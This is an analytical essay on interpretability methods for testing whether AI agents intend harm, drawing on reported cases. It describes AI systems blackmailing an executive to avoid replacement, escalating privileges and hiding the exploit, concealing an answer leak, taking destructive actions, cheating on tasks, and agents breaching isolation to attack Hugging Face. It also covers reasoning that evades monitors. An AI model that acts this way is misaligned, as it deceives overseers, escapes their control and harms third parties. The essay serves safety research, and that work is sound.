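In two sessions, early versions of the model also hid what they had done. In the first, the model didn't have permission to edit some files. It found a way to add code to a configuration file so that the code would run with unauthorized privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterward. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up, and the verbalizer's output described it as "cleanup to avoid detection".

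In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to avoiding suspicion were active while it chose the interval. No worrying features had been active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident.

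If misleading a reviewer counts as a harm, these sessions are the system card's best evidence that a model aimed at harm. The wider interval served only to prevent suspicion, so that part of the plan would have failed if it had not misled a reviewer. The first session is less clear, because keeping file comparisons clean could have been a sufficient reason for removing the code. The model might have had both reasons, in which case it still intended the concealment under Duff's version of the test.

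But these conclusions rest on the model's writing and the readouts from its activations. Anthropic does not report changing the concealment features to test whether the model would still have disabled the code or widened the interval. For the first session, a researcher could also change the prompt so that file comparisons ignore the configuration file, and tidiness would no longer be a reason to remove the code. If the model's remaining reason was to hide the exploit, suppressing the concealment features should then stop the clean-up. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

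### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises Sofroniew and colleagues' study of what makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 more or less likely to blackmail someone. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations as it read the stories, and extracted a vector for each emotion.

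In one check on the vectors, a user told the model that they had taken a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. Only the number giving the dose changed between prompts. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The "afraid" vector was therefore responding to more than alarming words. These prompts are close to a minimal pair for harm to a person, but the user had already taken the dose, so the prompts varied the danger to the user, not the effect of the model's own action on them.

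The blackmail scenario resembles the one Gurnee and colleagues used, in which an AI assistant learns that the executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran it on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely chooses blackmail.

The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read other people's desperate emails, including one in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Adding this vector or subtracting "nervous" raised the blackmail rate, while adding "calm" lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" also made blackmail more common, but with a large amount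 the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

Blackmail works by frightening the victim. If the executive didn't care who knew about the affair, the threat would fail, so by the plan-failure test the blackmailer intends to frighten him. The plan doesn't require exposing the affair, and it goes best if he gives in and nobody else finds out. So when the model exposed the affair under anger steering, it hurt him in a way that no longer served the plan. Hurting him may have become an end in itself, or the steering may have disrupted the model's planning. A researcher could apply the same amount of anger steering and tell the model that it will no longer be replaced. If the model wants to hurt him as an end in itself, it should still expose the affair.

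The steering results provide little evidence about the role of harm, because the "desperate" vector doesn't represent what blackmail does to the executive. It probably changes how urgently the model tries to avoid replacement. More urgency could lead to more blackmail whether an agent aims to cause his fear, treats it as a reason against blackmail, or gives it no weight. The result for "nervous" is more suggestive, because that vector could partly represent reluctance to hurt him, though it could also partly represent the risk of getting caught.

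The missing experiment would compare two prompts that differ only in the harm. In one, the executive is afraid of exposure. In the other, his wife and colleagues already know about the affair, so a threat wouldn't frighten him. If the model's prediction that the threat would frighten him causes the blackmail, patching in the second prompt's representation of his reaction should make blackmail less common. Outside researchers can't patch Claude's activations, but they could use Google's Gemma4-31B, whose weights are public. *Gemotions*, a replication project, applied the same method to that model using 171,000 generated stories. Anyone with enough computing power could run the missing comparison on it.

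### Emotions or situations

Anthropic calls these representations functional emotions, meaning that they influence the model's behaviour in ways that resemble the effects of human emotions, whether or not the model feels anything. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes instead that the model represents its situation, such as how few options it has, whether anyone is watching and whether it can reverse its actions. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation would also detect an agent running out of options. Steering with the vector would then work only because emotional language correlates with these situations.

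Peiris notes that the "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors both reduced destructive actions in Mythos Preview, although one represents an emotional state and the other a personality trait. This would make sense if both vectors made the model treat the situation as calling for care. Negative emotions also seem to have inconsistent effects. They reduced destructive actions, but desperation rose before the model cheated on tasks it couldn't complete. Peiris argues that the emotional explanation becomes hard to disprove if it allows different emotions to have different effects.

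Some of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. When Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris finds positive emotion about a wrong answer anomalous, but people are often pleased with wrong answers they believe are right.

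Peiris also discusses experiments in which adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 made it cheat more on impossible coding tasks while its writing stayed composed. Peiris argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, the model should have sounded desperate. Anthropic concludes that an emotion vector can change a model's behaviour without showing in its text. Anthropic's conclusion seems better supported, because the cause of an action doesn't have to show in what the model writes.

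The more serious objection is that vectors extracted from stories about 171 human emotions can't detect anything unrelated to all of them. Anthropic studied the two cover-ups with autoencoder features and the verbalizer, and reported no results from the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on those transcripts. If their activations barely changed while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on the desperation vector could miss an agent that was hiding what it had done.

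That result would be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents in the blackmail scenario. A researcher could separate the emotion from the situation by collecting stories in which a character calmly runs out of options and others in which a character despairs with many options left. Steering the model with a vector from each set during the blackmail scenario would show which one raises the blackmail rate.

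Whether the vector represents a lack of options or an emotion would affect how the blackmail results bear on intention. If it represents a lack of options, adding it is like telling the model that only blackmail will prevent its replacement. An agent that chooses means to its ends should then blackmail more often, and should stop if it finds a harmless way to avoid replacement. If the vector represents an emotion, it might instead make the model act rashly whatever its options are. In either case, the vector wouldn't represent harm to the executive, so the same comparison would be missing.

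*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the word "emotion" on neuroscientific grounds. The neural signature of each human emotion varies, whereas the researchers found one consistent representation for each emotion in Claude. Emotions in people and animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. According to the paper, Claude's representations influence its output without doing this. Even if the objection is right, it does not change the measured effects of steering on blackmail.

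### Awareness of transgression in later models

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for both versions reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to Anthropic, analyses of the model's internals indicate that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Anthropic had made a weaker claim about Mythos Preview, that its features indicated "some degree of awareness".

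If the claim is right, the model was aware of the problem, whereas Lynch and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that GPT-5.5 had simply missed it when it helped to deceive investors. This awareness may still have had no effect on the action, or the model may have counted the transgression against the action and gone ahead anyway. The phrase "in pursuit of a user's goals" suggests that the model was not aiming to cause damage, but the evidence for that is the task and the model's behaviour. Awareness could also matter for oblique intent, but only if the model represented the damage itself and not just that it was breaking a rule.

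To find out whether this awareness affected the choice, researchers would have to change the awareness and resample the action. The results from Mythos Preview are a poor guide to what would happen, partly because a feature's effect can change during training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview and its base model, which had only learned to predict text, continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. Further training had made cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour more common, and destructive actions and concealment modestly less common. Anthropic had difficulty tracing these changes to particular representations because the same feature often had different effects at different stages.

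In some cases it could trace a behaviour to training examples that had directly reinforced it, for instance by searching the training data for key phrases and commands. A model that learned a destructive command this way might use it out of habit. The model could then be aware of the transgression, but removing that awareness would not change the rate of destructive actions.

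## Choices spread over written reasoning and many steps

Patching is easiest to interpret when the model makes its choice in a single token. The agents in Anthropic's experiments wrote out reasoning, called tools and read the results, sometimes for many steps, before doing anything harmful. Whatever an agent writes becomes part of its input, so information about harm can pass from the activations into the text and back into the activations when the agent later reads it.

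### How text undoes a patch

Suppose the server-room agent reasons before it acts in version B, where cancelling the emergency alert protects a computing job and the engineer's death is a side effect. The agent reads the alarm, writes that the engineer has twenty minutes of air, and calls a tool to check how long the job will take. It then writes a second tool call that either cancels the alert or lets it through. If a researcher patches the harm representation only at this last step, the model's attention layers can still retrieve information from the earlier sentence about the air and rebuild what the patch removed.

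Patching the positions of that sentence too would help, but the agent may also have written "I should let this one through". This second sentence states the decision without mentioning harm, so removing harm information from it changes little, even if harm was the only reason the agent wrote it.

Some invented numbers show how misleading the result could be. The agent's reasoning is either the original text or text it wrote while the patch was on.

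| Reasoning text | Harm representation at the tool call | Probability of cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 0.30 |
| Original | Patched | 0.35 |
| Written under the patch | Original | 0.60 |
| Written under the patch | Patched | 0.70 |

Removing the harm representation throughout raises the probability of cancelling by 0.40. A researcher who patched only the tool call would find a rise of 0.05 and might conclude that the agent's knowledge of the harm had no effect on its choice.

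One remedy is to keep the patch on from the moment the agent reads the alarm, as in the last row. This measures the effect through the text and the activations together. Kompella and Mahajan's harm direction influenced refusals only when they added it at every step, which suggests that keeping the patch on can matter. But once the patched agent writes a different sentence, its run no longer lines up with the empty-room run, so there is no matching activation to copy. The researcher has to substitute an average value, which is closer to steering.

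Another option is to leave the activations alone and resample the reasoning until it doesn't state the harm. The prompt still mentions the engineer, so this only tests whether writing the harm down made a difference. The researcher can also hold the original text fixed, patch the activations and measure the remaining effect, as in the second row. With the text as the mediator, this is the direct effect, which is useful but is not the total effect.

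### How much of the influence is in the text

Written reasoning can carry the influence of a fact it never mentions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an answer they had not originally chosen. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning did not mention it in at least 80% of cases. Using mediation analysis, they found that such reasoning could still carry part of the hint's effect.

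In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint's influence builds up across a model's written reasoning. They took 40 questions on which a hint swayed a reasoning model, and for each chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so no single sentence contained the bias. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often precedes second thoughts, 30% less often when it had a hint.

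So deleting every sentence about the engineer may not remove her influence from the text. An agent that knows she is in danger might check the job's deadline more carefully, or look for another way to keep the power on, without mentioning her.

In other cases the written reasoning hardly affects the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the positions of a model's reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning. They compared the damage to the correct answer with the damage from replacing those at the same number of other positions. Their score runs from 0, where the reasoning positions matter no more than the others, to 1. Averaged over layers, it was 0.12 for the highest-scoring model and 0 for Qwen3-4B.

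Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model did not use its reasoning or that it took information from it in early layers and moved that information elsewhere before the patch. The score also counts any rise in the answer's probability as zero. So if the reference answer were "cancel", a sentence about the engineer that deterred the agent from cancelling would score zero. The method would have to keep the sign of the change before anyone could use it to test whether harm counted against the action.

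Whether the written reasoning matters seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested 100 questions with and without a cue to the answer. At least one written step affected the answer in 58% of responses without the cue, compared with 15% with it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares the text with the model's internal state by preserving one while corrupting the other. In Qwen3-8B, the internal state mattered more on ordinary tasks, and the text mattered more on a set of tasks the paper calls constitutive. The server-room choice is simple enough that an agent might settle it while reading the prompt. An agent that has to piece the danger together from a mailbox probably needs its notes more.

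### What a single token can stand for

Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment with inserted answers, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's tool call nearly always matched the answer already in its transcript, is an extreme case of text carrying a choice. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. Across 12,600 responses, two constants, the rates of harmful tool calls after each kind of answer, were nearly enough to predict the action. If w is the probability that the model's one-token answer is the harmful one:

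probability of a harmful tool call ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w

They also let the two constants vary with the type of goal, the type of harm and how strongly the model had leaned towards harm before it answered. This improved the predictions by only 0.013 on a measure where the two fixed constants had gained 0.592. Once the answer was in the transcript, the strength of the original leaning had almost no influence. Patching that began only at the tool call would probably have changed little, even if the harm had mattered a great deal to the model's answer.

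The result justifies measuring at the answer token in this kind of setup. If a patch cut the chance of a harmful answer from 80% to 30%, then under the formula, harmful tool calls would fall from about 79% to 32%. This assumes the patch acts only through the answer and is off by the time the model calls the tool.

A one-token test supports much weaker conclusions about an agent that can do other things. When Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the logit margin dropped by roughly 7.5, enough to turn a near-certain harmful answer into a near-certain refusal. The ranking of the conflicts stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.69. The test can therefore suggest which conflicts are the most dangerous, but not how often an agent will do harm in them.

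They then gave the model the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox and varied how much it had to work out:

| What the agent was told | Runs ending in the harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| The relevant messages, and that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45% |
| The relevant messages only | 25% |
| Nothing until it searched the mailbox | 3% |

The 3% harm rate is low partly because most of those runs ended in neither harm nor refusal. Among the runs that ended in one or the other, about one in six was harmful. A patch could lower the overall rate by making the agent more reluctant or by making it worse at finding the messages, and only the first would be evidence about how it weighs harm. Researchers should therefore report how often the agent reaches a decision separately from what it decides. They will also need about 840 complete runs per condition to distinguish a harm rate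 of 2.8% from one of 1.4% at two standard errors.

Jaipersaud and Creager also classified each run by how it ended, so a run with an attempted harm and a later refusal counted as a refusal. This method would be unsuitable for the server room scenario, where an agent that cancels the call and then changes its mind may already have killed someone.

### Resampling the reasoning behind blackmail

In a long run, the sentence that commits the agent to a plan may come well before the tool call. *Thought Branches* looks for such sentences in the blackmail scenario, using four reasoning models with public weights. Macar and colleagues collected 20 transcripts from each model that ended in blackmail. They cut each transcript at every sentence, had the model regenerate the rest 100 times from each cut, and compared the outcomes. The approach builds on sentence-level resampling in *Thought Anchors* (2025).

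A model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the transcript, and counted how many attempts this took. They then calculated:

importance = D(outcomes when the idea is absent everywhere ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

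Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models blackmailed because they had recognised their leverage and formed a plan, and that the statements about survival were closer to a justification after the fact.

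This is good evidence against taking a stated motive at face value, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt, and a model could plan a response to them without writing anything about survival. In the original experiments, models almost never blackmailed anyone when nobody threatened to replace them. Both results can be true if the threat affects the model's choice even though the sentence about it has no effect. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it is not definitive, because a model's text and its internal representations may differ.

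The importance score also has no sign, so a sentence that encouraged blackmail and one that discouraged it could score the same. For the server room, the researcher would do better to copy the same paper's experiment on how a model judges job applicants, which measured how the probability of "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. If the agent cancelled more often when it hadn't written that the engineer would die, the statement had made it less likely to cancel.

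Requiring an idea to stay out of the whole transcript can bias the comparison. An agent that decides early to let the call through has less reason to mention the death again, so keeping only the transcripts where it never comes up again partly selects for that decision. Researchers can avoid this by comparing outcomes immediately after one resampled sentence, but then the idea can come back. Keeping the harm representation patched during resampling would avoid both problems, since researchers wouldn't be choosing transcripts by their content.

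Resampling is a better method than editing the text by hand. Macar and colleagues tried inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for instance by raising doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other transcripts barely changed the outcome. Sentences the model had produced at that same point had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Models tend to ignore or correct text that they wouldn't have written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which alters one step of a model's reasoning and makes the model continue from there, likewise reports that reasoning can predict an answer without reliably controlling it. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that harm didn't matter. However, resampling a 50-sentence transcript at 100 continuations per sentence requires 5,000 continuations.

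### Inferring motive in the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out what real agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

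*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60%, and getting solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators used AI agents to classify the agents' writing, had no time to check the results in detail, and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

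The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Many were already confident that their task had no solution, so stealing one would have been of little use. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the program it had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. It dropped the attack once the attack no longer served the plan, which is roughly what Duff's test would look for.

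It is harder to tell what role harm played in the agents' choices. They intended to break in, since that was a means to their goal, but their plan didn't require any damage to Hugging Face. The agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some doubted that it was ethical. One agent declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or reboot the company's machines. Most carried on, and one wrote that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". An agent that writes down an objection and then acts against it may or may not have given the objection any weight.

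A researcher could resample from just before a hesitant agent joined the attack, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's destructive actions, while suppressing the agent's representation of the harm to Hugging Face. If agents then joined more often, that representation had been making them less likely to join. To separate the two main motives, the researcher could resample again, removing the expectation that the servers held information about the scorer but leaving the expectation of finding solutions, and see how many agents still joined.

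Messages between agents complicate this, because each agent's text was also input for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined it quickly, and about a quarter of the 100 that the investigators classified were partly following another agent's assignment. Patching one agent would leave the other agents' messages unchanged, which is fine for studying why that agent joined, given what it had read. To measure how much information about harm affected the attack as a whole, a researcher would have to patch all the agents from the start and rerun the whole episode.

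Nobody outside OpenAI could have run even the simpler test. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not query, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, so a rerun might not start from exactly the same state. To investigate motives this way after an incident, a developer would need to keep the model's weights and complete transcripts.

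### Reasoning that reveals less

The agents wrote freely about what they were doing, and the investigators could read what they wrote. Later models may write less of this down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that made up the other 5% of the agents in the attack. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

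These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. So the overview isn't evidence that Astra hides its motives in ordinary use. It does mean that an investigator couldn't safely treat a lack of incriminating reasoning as a sign of innocence. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

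If the server-room agent cancelled the call without having written anything about the engineer, resampling would reveal little because there would be no sentence about her to remove. Patching could still show whether her death affected the choice. In a first experiment, the researcher would hold the text fixed and patch the harm representation at the tool call. In a second, the researcher would keep the patch in place while the agent wrote its reasoning again. If the choice changed in the first experiment, the harm representation affected it without going through the text. If the choice changed only in the second, the harm representation had shaped reasoning that never mentioned the harm, as the hints did.

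An easier check is to run the same prompt many times and see whether any response mentions the harm. When the hint in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, extra samples made little difference. An agent that mentions the engineer in one run out of 16 has evidently registered her. If no run mentions her, the investigator still needs to examine the activations.

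## How the tests give wrong answers

If the server-room agent cancels the emergency call without writing anything about the trapped engineer, an investigator has to rely on tests of its activations. These tests can give false positives and false negatives. A patch can change the agent's choice through a route that the agent doesn't normally use. It can also have no effect even though information about the engineer's death helped to cause the choice.

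### Dormant pathways

Suppose the agent's knowledge of the danger is inert. An MLP layer contains a danger unit, which is 1 when the engineer is inside and 0 when the room is empty, but no later part of the model reads it. The layer also contains an idle unit, which is 0 on every real prompt but would affect the tool call if something changed it:

margin = 1 + 4 × (idle unit)

Neither unit influenced the agent's original choice to cancel, but a patch can make it seem that the agent cancelled because of the danger. The units start at (1, 0) in the occupied run and (0, 0) in the empty one. A researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the two units, from the empty run into the occupied run. Replacing the component along v changes the units to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the margin from 1 to −1 and the probability of cancelling from 73% to 27%.

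Patching along the direction (1, −1)/√2 produces the opposite error. The patched values are (0.5, 0.5) and the margin rises to 3, so the danger looks like a reason against cancelling. A researcher who searches for a direction with a particular effect could therefore find apparent evidence for either harm as aim or harm as cost in the same agent.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this geometry in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The misleading direction combines a part that tracks the concept but can't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but doesn't normally vary. They found a real example in GPT-2 small, on the task Zhang and Nanda also used, where the model has to name the other person in a short story. They used gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places earlier in the sentence.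 The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value over 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

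In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Such directions are easy to find in an MLP because its 3,072 hidden units feed a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

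They recommend the two comparisons in the table as checks. They also consider the residual stream safer to patch, because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it. In the server-room example, using a difference of means would also have avoided the error. The idle unit doesn't differ between occupied and empty rooms, so the direction would have contained only the danger unit, and patching that direction would have had no effect.

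In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of the search method, object to the word "illusion" and argue that the check can reject a correct direction. In a toy network from the original paper, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the middle value plus the last one. The last value carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should be the correct direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8, so the correct direction fails the check.

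This calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that scaling it up to length 1, as the original code did, would strengthen their point, but the scaled version changes the output all the way to 5. The readable part of the supposedly illusory direction does the same, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works in a larger model.

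Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name halves, but the answer stays the same. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues would expect such directions to fail on other facts.

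Both groups expect these directions to be common in MLPs. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how a network represents information, and a researcher who wants to control a model may not care whether the model was already using a pathway or the patch switched it on. The difference matters to someone investigating what produced the cancelled call, because a pathway that only the patch switched on did not produce it.

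### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can also combine values that are normal separately but never occur together. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the horizontal coordinate from one point on the edge and the vertical coordinate from another can produce a point outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common methods (mean differences, sparse autoencoders and learned directions) all moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

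Grant and colleagues call this "divergence" and don't think it always matters. It is harmless to many claims if later layers respond to the new activation as they would to a natural one. For example, if those layers depend only on whether a value is positive, raising it from 3 to 9 doesn't change their output. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs.

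Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to two members of class B, and the network classified both as A, one through unit 1 and the other only through unit 3. A difference of means can therefore still produce a false positive, although it avoids directions that never vary. In an extended version of the network, once another input changed, the same patched activation also made the network switch to a third class at a lower threshold than usual, which a test in one context would have missed.

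Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. Unit 3 doesn't matter if the claim is only that adding the difference can make the network answer "A", but it does if the claim is that the network normally recognises class A this way.

When a researcher copies the harm representation from the empty room into the occupied run, the later layers receive conflicting information that an engineer is behind a locked door and the oxygen is falling, but nobody will be harmed. The agent might treat this as a faulty alarm, which would make it more likely to cancel the alarm. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the agent had counted the engineer's death against cancelling. A better source for the patch is a prompt in which the engineer is inside but the door is about to unlock, because fewer of the surrounding facts conflict with her survival.

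Grant and colleagues propose a more general remedy for learned directions. While training the direction, they penalise patched activations that differ from the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced this divergence without making the patches less accurate. In artificial tasks, directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions moved the activations and repeat the interventions in several contexts.

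### Damage, refusal and tone

Damage from strong steering pushes the agent's choice towards 50%, as it does in patching, and the resulting error depends on the agent's original cancellation rate. Suppose the agent cancels 90% of calls in version A, where the death is useful to it, and 10% in version B, where the death is a side effect. Damage might change these rates to 60% and 40%. The drop in version A would make the harm representation look like a reason to cancel, and the rise in version B would make it look like a reason not to. The researcher would see the pattern expected if harm were an aim in version A and a cost in version B, although the steering had only made the agent more random.

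The best controls are still steering with random directions of the same size and swapping which tool kills the engineer. The researcher can also try weaker steering and ask the steered agent simple questions about the prompt, such as what each tool does.

A direction can leave the model working and still give the wrong answer because it carries something besides harm. Suppose an agent's harm signal has no influence on its choice, but the word "trapped" triggers a refusal signal that does:

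margin = 1 − refusal

In the occupied run, the harm signal is 5, the refusal signal is 3, and the margin is −2, so the agent cancels 12% of the time. Both signals are 0 in the empty run. The researcher's candidate direction has a component of 0.8 along harm and 0.6 along refusal. Patching it from the empty run lowers the refusal signal to −0.48, which raises the margin to 1.48 and the probability of cancelling to 81%. This makes it look as though knowledge of the harm was holding the agent back. If the researcher removes the refusal component from the direction and repeats the patch, the margin stays at −2.

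This correction could be too strong if the harm signal causes the refusal. Patching only the harm signal, early in the prompt, accounts for this because later layers can then recompute refusal from the patched value. If refusal falls as a result, the harm signal influenced the choice through refusal.

Tone can cause the same error. When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened harm-related features in Gemma, the model warned a user about the dangers of learning Spanish. A similar intervention might make the server-room agent wary of every tool. To check, the researcher could apply the same intervention when the agent is deciding whether to delete a duplicate log file. If the agent becomes more hesitant there too, the direction represents general caution, and its effect on the emergency call is weak evidence that the agent's representation of harm to the engineer caused its action.

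### Components that compensate

A patch can remove something that influenced the agent's choice and still have little effect, because other components make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave 1,209 prompts about facts to a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer pushed towards the original answer.

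When an earlier attention layer was removed, a later one often raised the leading answer's score more than before. In the paper's examples, layer 20 partly compensated in this way. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused them.

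If a component carrying information about the engineer's death adds 3 to the margin for cancelling, compensation of 70% would leave a measured effect of only 0.9. The researcher would underestimate the component's influence and might dismiss the effect as noise, though it would still have the right sign. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was incomplete on average in the later part of the network, so a sensitive enough experiment should still detect an effect.

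They measured pushes towards an answer and did not establish whether later layers also replace missing features. If a later layer in the server room case restores the push towards cancelling but not the information about the death, the patched agent may cancel for a different reason than the original agent did. The unchanged action would then be poor evidence that the original agent's knowledge of the harm had no effect on its choice.

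To detect compensation, the researcher can record the values of the later components before and after the patch. Holding those components at their original values shows the patched component's direct contribution, which here would be the full 3. But this also blocks any real influence that passes through them, so the researcher also needs the result of the ordinary patch.

### Two sufficient causes

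Compensation starts when something removes the original cause. Two causes can also be active together, each sufficient by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the philosopher Ned Hall's example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. If either hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time implies that neither rock broke it.

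Suppose two components, P and Q, both carry the information that the engineer will die, and this information makes the agent in version A cancel. The table uses invented numbers to compare two arrangements. One is Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, where both components are active and either alone is enough. In the other, Q is a backup that is normally inactive and restores 70% of the effect when P is missing.

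| Removed | Probability of cancelling if either is enough | Probability of cancelling if Q is a backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| P | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| P and Q | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If either component is enough on its own, removing only one doesn't reveal that the death matters, while removing both nearly stops the agent from cancelling. If Q is a backup, the researcher can find P straight away but must remove P to find Q. Mueller thinks backups are easier to discover because a researcher can remove a component already known to matter and look for new effects. Two sufficient causes provide no such starting point. Among 1,000 components there are 499,500 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows much faster.

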